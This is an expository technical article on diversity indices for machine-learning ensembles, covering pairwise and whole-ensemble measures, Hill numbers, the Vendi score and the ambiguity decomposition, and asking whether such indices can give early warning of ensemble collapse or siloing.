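# Ensemble diversity metrics as early warnings of siloing and collapse in machine-learning systems

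## What ensemble diversity is and what it is meant to warn of

An ensemble is a set of machine-learning models, called members, that work on the same problem and whose outputs are combined into one answer. If the members output numbers or probabilities, engineers usually average them. If they output class labels ("spam", "not spam"), engineers usually take a majority vote. Engineers get members that differ by training each one on a different random sample of the data, a method called bagging, or by training the same neural network from different random starting weights. A diversity index is any number that summarises how much the members, or their outputs, differ. Some researchers and engineers hope that such an index could also give early warning when members become too similar or too different, because it might change before anything visibly breaks.

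Combining models helps because their errors can cancel. Suppose the true value is 10. If two models predict 8 and 12, their average is 10. If they predict 12 and 14, their average is 13, which is off by 3, the same as the average error of the two models. The models disagree in the second case too, but both predictions are too high, so the errors don't cancel.

Voting has the same property, and there one can count the cases. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, took three classifiers and ten items, and let each classifier be right on exactly six. That leaves twelve errors to spread over the ten items, and there are 28 ways to do it. Three of them show the range:

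| How the twelve errors fall | Share of items on which a pair differs (one right, one wrong) | Accuracy of the vote | Items on which at least one member is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three members wrong on the same four items | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| One member wrong on each of nine items, all three wrong on the tenth | 0.6 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Two members wrong on each of six items | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |

The majority-vote gain (the accuracy of the vote minus that of the best single member) therefore ranges from +0.3 to −0.2, even though the members' accuracy stays the same. If errors were independent, the vote's expected accuracy would be 0.648. Twelve of the 28 arrangements beat this, eleven leave the vote at 0.6, and five make it worse than a single member. An index based on pairwise disagreement would not distinguish three of the arrangements, in which every pair of members differs on exactly four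 items but the vote scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Dietterich stated in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* that an ensemble beats its members if and only if they are accurate (better than random guessing) and diverse (they make different errors). Many people still repeat this condition, but his supporting calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Without independence, the condition can fail. In the bottom row of the table, the members are accurate and make different errors, but their vote still does worse than they do.

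### What can differ between members

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) found no generally accepted definition of diversity. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) still reported dozens of competing measures, with agreement only for ensembles that average numerical predictions. This is partly because members can differ in several ways at once: in their predictions, their errors, their internal representations (the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer) and, for language models, the text they generate.

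When there are more than two classes, two ensemble members can make different predictions and both be wrong, as when one labels a photograph of a dog "wolf" and the other labels it "fox". This cannot happen with only two classes, because if the members disagree, exactly one is right. Comparing errors, unlike comparing predictions, also requires knowing the correct answers, which is why Kuncheva and Whitaker call a member's record of right and wrong its "oracle output".

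An index computed from that record can still fail to reflect accuracy. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of three members, two always right and one always wrong. An index based on how evenly the members split is at its maximum, and the vote is always right. If a copy of the bad member replaces one of the good ones, the index does not change, but the vote is always wrong.

Internal representations are even further from behaviour. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its internal vectors but not its answers. Penalties that push members apart during training can also go wrong. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) deals with networks built from several sub-networks, called experts, and points to a flaw in one earlier penalty on overlap between them. The experts' outputs can shrink to zero, which lowers the penalty without adding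 useful variety.

Tieman and Markou (2026) tested this directly for generated text in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected answers from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair's answers differed in meaning. They then measured how often the same pairs chose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, after correcting for chance. Difference in meaning barely predicted shared errors: the shared-error score was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the pairs furthest apart. A second measure, which uses file compression to find regularities in the order of the characters, predicted them better. On that measure, the score fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. This is a correlation within one set of models, but it shows that two models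 can write about different things and still fail together.

### Two opposite failures

Collapse is a loss of variety in which members become near-copies of one another or their outputs shrink to a few types. Model collapse is a narrower term for the degradation of models trained repeatedly on model-generated text or images. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways in which groups of AI agents fail. The term means that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* explains why an operator may not notice. When several agents check a piece of work and all agree, their agreement looks like confirmation even if they are all wrong in the same way. Both texts are risk analyses and contain no measurements of their own, but the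 logic holds for any vote, because extra votes from copies add no information.

Ensemble members can become near-copies of each other without anyone intending it. *The Arbitrary-Placement Problem in Entropy-Minimizing Selection, and a Residual-Entropy Formulation* (2026) starts from the puzzling result that a rule for selecting the correct expert did not make the ensemble more accurate. It tests two explanations, one of which is that experts trained on the same data had become so alike that it hardly mattered which one the rule picked.

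Siloing is the opposite failure. The term is not established in ensemble research, but a working definition is that members split into narrow specialities with so little overlap that few of them can check or replace one another. The nearest established terms are "specialisation" and "niche partitioning", which researchers mostly use for something they want. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026), for example, treats the division of labour among competing learners as the goal, and tries to explain why it was weaker on traffic data, where the conditions overlap.

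Whether specialisation does harm depends on how the system combines its members. In the bottom row of the table above, all three members are right on four items, and on each of the other six a single member is right and the other two outvote it. This is the worst arrangement for voting. But at least one member is right on each of the ten items, so a perfect router, a component that sends each item to the best member for it, would score 1.0, which no other row allows. On those six items, however, the router depends on a single specialist, and if that specialist fails, no other member has the answer.

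Collapse lowers disagreement, while siloing tends to raise it. An alarm that triggers only when disagreement falls would therefore miss siloing, and might even register it as an improvement.

The hope that variety protects a system comes largely from ecology. Ecologists distinguish functional diversity, the variety of roles that species play, from response diversity, the variety of ways in which species with the same role react to a change. Elmqvist and colleagues set out this idea in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience* (2003). According to the insurance hypothesis, a meadow keeps growing through a drought if some of its grasses tolerate dryness and make up for those that do not. *Assessing and managing freshwater ecosystems vulnerable to environmental change* points out that if all the species in a role respond alike, having more of them adds no resilience. A collapsed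 ensemble is in that position, with plenty of redundancy but no response diversity, while a siloed one has functional diversity but no redundancy. The ecological evidence is mixed. In *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities*, Pitzer, Zieschank and colleagues (2026) moved pieces of German grassland into a common garden and changed how often they were mown and fertilised. Plots with more response diversity had steadier function but tended to lose species. In *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability*, Kunze, Petchey and colleagues (2025) combined 14,175 simulated communities with data from 134 experiments on short disturbances. The average response of the species determined how stable a community was, and response diversity was related to stability only where species did not interact.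 According to *Climate is stronger than you think*, forest studies have found the effect absent, small or highly dependent on context. Tieman and Markou apply the distinction to language models, and *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses an ecological index, the effective number of types, to count distinct models.

### Three claims that need different evidence

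The most modest claim is that diversity explains why an ensemble beats its members. It concerns ordinary data at one moment, and can be settled by a proof or by an experiment that holds the members' accuracy fixed and varies only where their errors fall. Accuracy has to be fixed because better members have less room to disagree. If two members differ whenever exactly one of them is right, two that are each right on 60% of inputs can differ on as many as 80%, while two that are each right on 95% can differ on at most 10%. An index of diversity can therefore seem to predict performance when it only reflects how good the members are. This is the capability confound, and it affects the other two claims as well. It is also one reason to be wary of "more diversity" as a goal. Wood and colleagues conclude that diversity should be traded off against the quality of the members, not maximised.

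A stronger claim is that a more diverse ensemble is more robust, meaning that it keeps more of its accuracy when inputs are corrupted, altered by an attacker, or different from the training data (distribution shift). This does not follow from the modest claim, because errors that cancel on clear photographs may coincide on blurred ones. To support it, one would take many ensembles with the same accuracy on clean data, measure their diversity on that data, and check whether the more diverse ones lose less accuracy when conditions change. Wood and colleagues mention protection against attacks and shifted inputs among the practical reasons to want diversity, but add that work on these uses has no common approach. Some researchers pick an index from the older literature and others invent their own, so evidence that one index works is little evidence that another will.

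A diversity metric can give early warning only if it changes before the system fails. Comparing many ensembles on a single day cannot establish this, however strong the correlation. Establishing it requires repeated measurements of the same system, the date it failed, and similar systems that did not fail. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) claims to prove that entropy, a standard measure of variety, gives no advance notice in systems that amplify their own feedback and have a limited supply of novelty, because they lose their variety in a sudden jump. The result depends on its assumptions, which the paper applies to generative models, economic institutions and biological populations alike, and that is a lot to cover with one mathematical structure. Still, the possibility of a sudden jump is a reason to ask for time series from real systems and to distrust smooth curves drawn between two points.

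### What an early warning has to do

A useful alarm has to come long enough before a failure for someone to act on it, and this interval is called the lead time. It should raise few false alarms in systems that stay healthy and miss few of the failures that occur. It also has to add information to what the operator can already see, which for an ensemble is usually its accuracy.

Beekeeping shows how a plausible signal can fall short on all of these. Theory predicts that a system close to a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Its measurements should then swing more widely (rising variance), and each should resemble the last more closely (rising autocorrelation). Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, asked whether these signs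 could warn of the collapse of honey bee colonies. They separated three questions: whether the system can produce the signal, whether anyone can detect it in realistic data, and whether it helps to predict the outcome better than ordinary measurements alone.

The researchers' mathematical models of a colony do slow down before collapse, but the slowing was hard to detect. In simulations, a year of data gave no lasting statistically significant signal at any sampling rate, and even in much longer series the signals took about 1,600 days to emerge. To test prediction, they used temperature records from ten real hives, five mite-infested ones that eventually collapsed and five treated ones that survived. They scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on readings taken every 20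 minutes, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. Mean temperature, which can be used without any theory of tipping points, scored 0.57 and 0.66.

Mean temperature was still a poor alarm. Even with the best threshold Proverbio and colleagues found for the daily data, it missed two of the five hives that died and gave false alarms in all five healthy ones. Some alarms came weeks before the break in the temperature record, but nobody had recorded exactly when each colony died, so the true lead time is unknown. Ten hives are too few to estimate any of these scores with confidence. But the simplest measurement of the system's state did best, which should worry anyone with a theoretically attractive index.

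*Science at Risk* (2025) describes a more hopeful case, in which analyses of whale body size and historical catches suggest that signs of the 20th-century collapse of whale populations were detectable up to 40 years ahead. But researchers found those signs afterwards, when they already knew about the collapse. The same text notes that such signals predict less well as the time series gets shorter, and few machine-learning systems have decades of records.

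A diversity index is worth watching if it changes before an ensemble's accuracy does, or if it distinguishes ensembles that will fail from equally accurate ones that will not. Correct labels often arrive weeks after the predictions, or never. In that case, an index that needs only the members' predictions could be useful even if it were only a proxy for current accuracy.

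## How diversity indices are computed and what they miss

Most of the older diversity indices need the correct answers, because they start by counting when members are right and when they are wrong. For two members that answer the same N inputs, there are only four counts:

| | Member 2 right | Member 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 right | a | b |
| Member 1 wrong | c | d |

Kuncheva and Whitaker list four indices that use nothing else:

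- Disagreement, (b + c)/N, is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two members is right.
- The double-fault rate, d/N, is the share on which both are wrong.
- The Q statistic, which Yule introduced in 1900, is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc). It runs from −1 to 1, with an expected value of 0 if the two members' errors are independent.
- The correlation coefficient ρ divides the same difference, ad − bc, by the square root of (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d). It has the same sign as Q and is never further from zero.

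With a = 60, b = 20, c = 10 and d = 10, disagreement is 0.30, the double-fault rate is 0.10, Q is 0.50 and ρ is 0.22. For a larger ensemble, each index is the average of its values over all pairs of members.

Q equals 1 whenever one member is wrong on every input the other gets wrong. For example, if one member is wrong on 10 of 100 inputs and another is wrong on the same 10 and 40 more, they disagree on 40 inputs, but their Q is 1, the same as for exact copies. Q is −1 when two members are never wrong together, but also when they are never right together.

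*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) uses two more indices from the same table to study ensembles of language models. "Strict diversity", (b + c + d)/N, is the share of inputs on which at least one of the pair is wrong. The Jaccard overlap, d/(b + c + d), is the share of those inputs on which both are wrong.

### Indices for the whole ensemble

The other six indices in Kuncheva and Whitaker's list are computed from all the members at once. Let L be the number of members, l the number that are right on a given input, and p the members' mean accuracy.

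| Index | How to compute it | Value for more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Vote entropy (E) | Take the smaller of l and L − l, divide by the largest value it could have, and average over inputs | Higher |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance (KW) | Average l(L − l)/L² over inputs | Higher |
| Kappa (κ) | 1 − disagreement/(2p(1 − p)) | Lower |
| Difficulty (θ) | Take the variance of l/L across inputs | Lower |
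| Generalised diversity | Pick a random failure of a random member, and find the chance that another random member is right on that input | Higher |
| Coincident failure diversity | The same chance, but averaged over inputs with at least one failure, each input counting once | Higher |

The vote entropy measures only how evenly the members split and, despite its name, contains no logarithm. Kappa, which comes from studies of agreement between human raters, compares the observed disagreement with 2p(1 − p), the disagreement expected from members of accuracy p if their errors were independent. A kappa of 0 therefore means that members disagree as often as expected by chance, and exact copies have a kappa of 1.

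The difficulty index measures whether the same inputs are hard for all members of an ensemble. It is the variance, across inputs, of the fraction of members that are right. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate it with seven members, each right on 60 of 100 inputs. The variance is 0.240 if all seven are right on the same 60 inputs, 0.034 if their errors are independent, and 0.004 if they mostly fail on different inputs.

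The two failure-based indices differ only in how they weight inputs. An input on which five members fail counts five times in generalised diversity and once in coincident failure diversity. Kim also examines focal diversity, a more recent related index, which computes a similar ratio for each member using only the inputs where that member fails, then averages the results.

### Fewer signals than names

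Several of these indices are the same number in different units. On an input where l of the L members are right, l(L − l) pairs contain one right and one wrong member, out of L(L − 1)/2 pairs in all. Average disagreement is therefore the average over inputs of 2l(L − l)/(L(L − 1)). KW is the average of l(L − l)/L². Dividing the second by the first leaves a constant:

KW = (L − 1)/(2L) × disagreement

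In an ensemble of three, KW is always exactly a third of disagreement. Anyone who plots both over time has plotted one curve twice.

Another identity links disagreement to accuracy. In the two-by-two table, the first member is wrong on c + d inputs and the second on b + d, so their average error rate is (b + c + 2d)/(2N). Splitting this into two fractions gives:

1 − mean accuracy = double-fault rate + ½ × disagreement

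In the example with 100 inputs, the members' average error is 0.25, which is the double-fault rate of 0.10 plus half of the disagreement rate of 0.30. The identity still holds when each term is averaged over pairs, so it applies to ensembles of any size. It also shows why a rise in disagreement is ambiguous. If disagreement rises by 0.10 and the double-fault rate stays the same, the members' mean accuracy has fallen by 0.05. If mean accuracy stays the same, the double-fault rate must have fallen by 0.05.

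Kim points out that once an analyst adjusts for mean accuracy in a linear regression, what remains of the double-fault rate is exactly −½ times what remains of disagreement, so the two can't give independent evidence. Strict diversity is the sum of the double-fault rate and disagreement, so a linear regression that includes all three as predictors has no unique solution.

The overlap goes further. Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, rewrote six indices (disagreement, double-fault, KW, kappa, difficulty and generalised diversity) and found that, for a given number of members and inputs, each depends on only two quantities. One is mean accuracy. The other is the sum, over all inputs, of the squared number of members that are wrong. Disagreement can stand in for that sum, which gives short formulas:

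- difficulty = p(1 − p) − KW
- generalised diversity = disagreement/(2(1 − p))

We can check these identities on an example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, an ensemble of three members that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs and have a disagreement of 0.511. From this disagreement and the accuracy of 0.6, the identities give a KW of 0.170, a double-fault rate of 0.144, a kappa of −0.065, a difficulty of 0.070 and a generalised diversity of 0.639. Kuncheva and Whitaker get the same values from the definitions, although their printed values for E and KW are swapped.

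The correlation coefficient joins the group when all members are equally accurate, because it then equals kappa. Vote entropy joins when there are three members, because it is then 1.5 times disagreement. For ensembles of three equally accurate members, only Q and coincident failure diversity can therefore produce rankings that differ from the group's. Both did so when Kuncheva and Whitaker listed every such ensemble on 30 inputs, and no other index did.

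If ten indices rise together, they may reflect a single change. They also don't determine majority-vote accuracy, which depends on how many inputs more than half the members get right. In the earlier ten-item example, three arrangements had the same disagreement but majority-vote accuracies of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Every pair of members in all three has the same two-by-two table (a = 4, b = c = d = 2), so no pairwise index can distinguish the arrangements. Coincident failure diversity does, with values of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.75, because it depends on more than mean accuracy and the sum of squares.

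Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, found an exact link to the vote by separating two kinds of dissent. Good diversity is the share of members' answers that dissent from a correct vote, and bad diversity is the share that dissent from a wrong one. On an input where the vote is right, the dissenters are the members that are wrong, so the vote's error (zero) is the members' average error minus the dissent. Where the vote is wrong, the dissenters are the members that are right, so the vote's error (one) is the members' average error plus the dissent. Averaging over inputs gives:

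vote error = mean member error − good diversity + bad diversity

In the three arrangements just mentioned, good diversity is 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and bad diversity is 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The members' error of 0.4 therefore becomes a vote error of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These two measures add little as an alarm, because computing them requires knowing where the vote was wrong, which already gives the vote's accuracy.

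### A siloed ensemble that looks diverse

Suppose an ensemble has three members and its inputs are divided into three equal blocks, one assigned to each member. The vote counts as right only if at least two members are right. In case A, each member is right only on its own block, and in case B, each member is wrong only on its own block.

In case A, any two members differ on their own two blocks and are both wrong on the third, so the proportions are a = 0 and b = c = d = 1/3. In case B, they also differ on their own two blocks but are both right on the third, so a = b = c = 1/3 and d = 0. The product ad is zero in both cases, so Q is −1.

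| | Case A: right only on own block | Case B: wrong only on own block |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Accuracy of the vote | 0% | 100% |
| Disagreement | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Q | −1 | −1 |
| Correlation and kappa | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Vote entropy | 1 | 1 |
| KW | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Difficulty | 0 | 0 |
| Double-fault rate | 1/3 | 0 |
| Generalised diversity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coincident failure diversity | 0.5 | 1 |

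Case A is a siloed ensemble. On every input, exactly one member is right and the other two outvote it. Of the four pairwise indices, only the double-fault rate distinguishes case A from case B. Two of the whole-ensemble indices also do, and both count failures.

The other seven indices have the same value in both cases because they do not change when "right" and "wrong" are exchanged throughout, which turns case A into case B. Kuncheva and Whitaker discuss this symmetry and mark six of their ten indices as symmetric. They mark difficulty as asymmetric, but it is a variance of the shares l/L, and that variance stays the same when every share becomes 1 − l/L, so difficulty is symmetric too.

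The double-fault rate succeeds here only because mean accuracy differs between the two cases, which is the simplest form of the capability confound. By the second identity, the rate equals the members' average error minus half their disagreement. Disagreement is the same in both cases, so the whole difference of 1/3 comes from mean accuracy, which an operator with labelled data can already measure.

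Tang and colleagues proved that, at a given mean accuracy, each of their six indices reaches its most diverse value when the same number of members is right on every input. Case A meets this condition, so by all six indices, no ensemble with a mean accuracy of 1/3 can be more diverse than this one, even though its vote is always wrong.

An ensemble could also drift from case B to case A one input at a time. On each affected input, the number of correct members would fall from two to one. Disagreement would stay at 2/3 throughout, and KW and vote entropy would not change either, while the vote's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

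A perfect router would score 100% in both cases, but in case A it would depend on a single specialist for each input. The share of inputs on which exactly one member is right is a simple measure of this danger. It is 1 in case A and 0 in case B, but it is not among the ten indices.

### Counting types of output

An operator who does not yet have the correct answers must measure diversity from the members' outputs alone. For numerical predictions, the usual index is ambiguity, the average squared distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble's prediction. Predictions of 8 and 12 have a mean of 10 and an ambiguity of 4. For class labels, the operator can count how often two members give different labels. With two classes, this is the same as the disagreement defined above, but with more classes it also counts pairs that give different wrong labels. If the wrong members in case A always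 give different wrong labels, all three members differ on every input and label disagreement rises to 1. The siloed ensemble then looks more diverse than the one in case B, which has a label disagreement of 2/3 and a vote that is always right.

Generated text needs a different measure because an open question has no fixed list of answers. One approach is to sort the outputs into types and measure how evenly they are spread. If the types have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the Shannon entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). It is 0 if all outputs are of one type and ln S if S types are equally common. Entropy can understate the loss of types. If a model goes from using eight types equally to using four equally, it loses half its types, but its entropy falls by only a third, from 2.08 to 1.39.

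Taking the exponential fixes this, because it turns 2.08 back into 8 and 1.39 back into 4. The result is an effective number, the number of equally common types that would give the same value. It belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, with one member for each value of a parameter q:

Hill number of order q = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 1 the formula divides by zero, but its limit is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. *Spread* (2012) notes that four values of q recover classical ecological measures, and that the Hill number never increases as q grows. The table applies these four values to a model that gives one type of answer 70% of the time and three others 10% each, and then to the same model after one of the rare types disappears.

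| q | What it amounts to | Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10% | Shares of 70, 15 and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of types | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | Exponential of the Shannon entropy | 2.56 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 1 divided by the chance that two random outputs share a type | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| ∞ | 1 divided by the share of the commonest type | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014), in *How to partition diversity*, call q a "viewpoint parameter" because rare types count for less as q increases. The choice of q matters for early warning because, if a collapse begins with the loss of rare outputs, an index with q = 0 falls by a quarter here while an index with q = ∞ doesn't move. But indices with low q are also the noisiest. A type with a true share of 1% is missing from about 37% of samples of 100 outputs, so a simple count of types (q = 0) will often fall when the system hasn't changed.

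Hill numbers treat any two types as completely different. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* applies the Hill number of order 1 to the models themselves, each with equal weight, so the index equals the number of models. Sixteen models score 16 even if they are nearly identical. The study trains its models on separate pieces of data to make them differ, but the index does not measure whether they do.

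### Taking similarity into account

Leinster and Cobbold's index corrects for this with a table of similarities between types, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. For each type, the index adds up the shares of all types, each multiplied by its similarity to that type. This sum measures how ordinary the type is, and it replaces the type's own share in a weighted version of the Hill formula. With two equally common types whose similarity is 0.8, each sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the effective number is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, compared with 2 for an ordinary Hill number.

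Analysts often have distances between types rather than similarities. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) gives a standard conversion, in which similarity is e^(−u × distance) and u is a scaling factor. The result can depend heavily on u. For two equally common types at a distance of 1, the effective number of types is 1.05 if u is 0.1 and 1.99 if u is 5.

The Vendi score removes the need for types. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with n individual outputs and a function that gives the similarity of any two, and proceed as follows:

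1. Fill an n × n table with the similarities, with 1 on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which measure how much of the sample lies along each of n independent directions. The similarity function has to be of a kind (positive semidefinite) that rules out negative eigenvalues, and they always add up to 1.
4. Treat the eigenvalues as shares, compute their Shannon entropy and take its exponential.

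The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all n outputs are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the method to other orders q, which lets users choose how much weight rare outputs get.

Both of these similarity-weighted indices are effective numbers, but they can give different values for the same outputs. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so the Vendi score is 1.38, while Leinster and Cobbold's index is 1.11. A threshold that suits one index would therefore be wrong for the other. The Vendi score also can't exceed the number of outputs, so it is safest to compare samples of equal size.

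Friedman and Dieng prefer their Vendi score to average pairwise dissimilarity, a simpler and very common index. With k equally common and fully distinct types, average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/k. It rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when two types become four, but only from 0.875 to 0.938 when eight become sixteen. The Vendi score doubles in both cases. Average dissimilarity would therefore barely fall early in a collapse, as sixteen types became eight.

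A Vendi score needs no labels or reference data, but it doesn't measure quality, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does. The siloed vote shows why if we compute a Vendi score for its three members, defining the similarity of two members as the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong. That similarity is 1/3 for every pair in both case A and case B, so both cases score 2.7 out of a possible 3.

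### Variety within members and between them

When several models produce text, the variety in their pooled output can come from two places. Each model may vary its own answers, or each may repeat itself while differing from the others. Ecologists face the same question with species in neighbouring sites, and they separate three quantities:

- Gamma is the effective number of types in the pooled output of all members.
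- Alpha is the average effective number within a single member.
- Beta is gamma divided by alpha. It is the effective number of distinct members.

The table shows four models that give four types of answer to the same question. The values use q = 1, and alpha is the exponential of the members' average entropy. The last column is the index that Reeve and colleagues call redundancy, which equals the number of members divided by beta when the members are equally weighted and q = 1.

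| What the four models do | Gamma | Alpha | Beta | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied: every model gives all four types equally often | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Partly siloed: each model gives its own favourite type 70% of the time and the others 10% each | 4 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 2.56 |
| Siloed: each model gives only its own type | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Collapsed: all models give the same single type | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

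Gamma stays at 4 in the first three rows, so an operator who watches only the pooled output would catch a collapse but miss siloing. Alpha falls in both failures, so it can be used to detect a failure but not to identify which one. Beta rises with siloing but is 1 for both varied and collapsed models. An operator needs two of the three numbers to tell the states apart.

A beta of 1 also means that the members produce the same mixture of outputs. Four copies of one varied model would do the same, so the first row is compatible with having only one model.

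Pooling over different inputs can mislead in a similar way. Four identical classifiers that label photographs of four equally common animals will produce four labels equally often, which gives an alpha of 4 and a beta of 1, but the variety comes from the photographs. On any single photograph, the classifiers all give the same label, and all three indices are 1. Detecting copies requires computing the split separately for each input or prompt and then averaging.

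An overall beta can also hide which member is unusual. Reeve and colleagues give formulas for individual groups (here, models) and argue that these numbers are more useful than the overall ones. Suppose three models always give one type of answer and the fourth always gives another. The overall beta is 1.75, but the three matching models each have a beta of 1.33 and a redundancy of 3, while the fourth has a beta of 4 and a redundancy of 1. A redundancy of 1 means that no other member produces that model's output, which is close to the definition of siloing. It does not show whether the lone model is an indispensable specialist or just wrong.

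Most ecologists define beta as the ratio of gamma to alpha, but some subtract alpha from gamma instead, and there are several ways to average alpha. Reeve and colleagues found no consensus beyond the need for some simple mathematical relationship among the three, so a reported beta means little without its formula. The Vendi score can be split in a similar way, but only when groups of outputs have no similarity to each other. Friedman and Dieng show that the score of the whole is then the weighted geometric mean of the groups' scores multiplied by the effective number of groups, which is 4 for four siloed models of equal size.

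### Labels, categories and embeddings

The indices differ in whether they need correct answers and in what the analyst has to choose before computing them.

| Index | Needs correct answers? | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Double-fault rate, Q, correlation, kappa, difficulty, generalised diversity, coincident failure diversity, good and bad diversity | Yes | What counts as a right answer |
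| Disagreement, vote entropy and KW, in their right/wrong versions | Only with more than two classes | What counts as a right answer |
| Disagreement between predicted labels | No | When two answers count as the same |
| Ambiguity | No | The scale of the output |
| Hill numbers; alpha, beta and gamma | No | The categories, and q |
| Leinster and Cobbold's index, Vendi score | No | The similarity function, and q |

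With two classes, disagreement, vote entropy and KW can be computed without labels because they depend only on how many ensemble members vote for each class, not on which class is correct.

The last column lists the drawbacks of indices that need no labels. Indices that count types require someone to decide what a type is, and a poor decision can reverse the result. Suppose four copies of one model each write 100 answers, and the analyst counts two answers as the same type only if they match word for word. Long answers rarely match exactly, so suppose all 400 count as different types. Alpha is then 100, gamma is 400 and beta is 4, which makes the copies look completely siloed even though they are the same model. Categories that are too broad cause the opposite error. Friedman and Dieng examined image generators that produced every labelled category in their training data and so seemed to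 have lost no diversity. Using the Vendi score, they found that the generated images could still be less diverse than the training images.

Similarity between texts is usually measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. What counts as similar depends on how the network was trained. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 indices that work on embeddings. They built series of datasets in which one of three properties increased in five steps: the number of categories (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance) or the distance between categories (disparity). They scored each index by the rank correlation between its ordering of the datasets and the correct ordering, where 1 is a perfect match.

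Six indices scored at least 0.9 on all three properties when tested on simulated points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. The best index on the Wikipedia sentences, which summarises a graph of the embeddings, averaged 0.88, and the Vendi score averaged 0.77. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice in earlier work, scored about half as high on the sentences as on the simulated points. No index responded to only one of the three properties, so an operator who sees an index drop cannot tell from it whether categories have vanished, become less even or moved closer together.

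The choice of embedding changed some of these results. Average pairwise distance captured both variety and balance poorly with one network and reasonably well with another, while with a third it captured balance well but variety poorly. An embedding trained to recognise writing style could not detect diversity of meaning. The same index name can also refer to different computations. Su and colleagues found that Cevallos and colleagues use "Remote-Clique" for the sum of all pairwise distances, while Cox and colleagues use it for their mean. With the sum, a larger sample looks more diverse simply because it contains more pairs.

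Passing these tests is also easier than giving an early warning. The variety series went from 10 categories to 50 in steps of 10, and an index passed if it got the order right. An operator needs to notice the loss of one or two categories out of 50 despite ordinary week-to-week variation in outputs, and the benchmark did not test changes that small.

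## What the mathematics proves about diversity and error

For ensembles that average numerical predictions, diversity and error are linked by an exact identity, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived in a few lines. Take one input whose true value is y. Let qᵢ be the prediction of member i, and let q̄ be the average prediction. The distance from a member to the truth splits into the distance from the member to the ensemble and the distance from the ensemble to the truth:

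qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y). Now average over the members. The last term disappears, because q̄ − y is the same for every member and deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives the ambiguity decomposition:

ensemble squared error = mean squared error of the members − ambiguity

It also holds for weighted averages, as long as the weights sum to 1, and for averages over any set of inputs. With positive weights, ambiguity can't be negative, so the ensemble is never worse than its members are on average. It can still be worse than its best member. Suppose two members predict 8 and 13, so that the ensemble predicts 10.5:

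| | True value is 10 | True value is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of the two members | 4 and 9 | 49 and 4 |
| Mean squared error of the members | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| Ambiguity | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Squared error of the ensemble | 0.25 | 20.25 |

When the true value moves from 10 to 15, the ensemble's error becomes 81 times as large, about five times the error of the member that predicted 13. Ambiguity stays at 6.25 because its formula does not include the true value, so nobody could detect the increase in error from the spread of the predictions alone.

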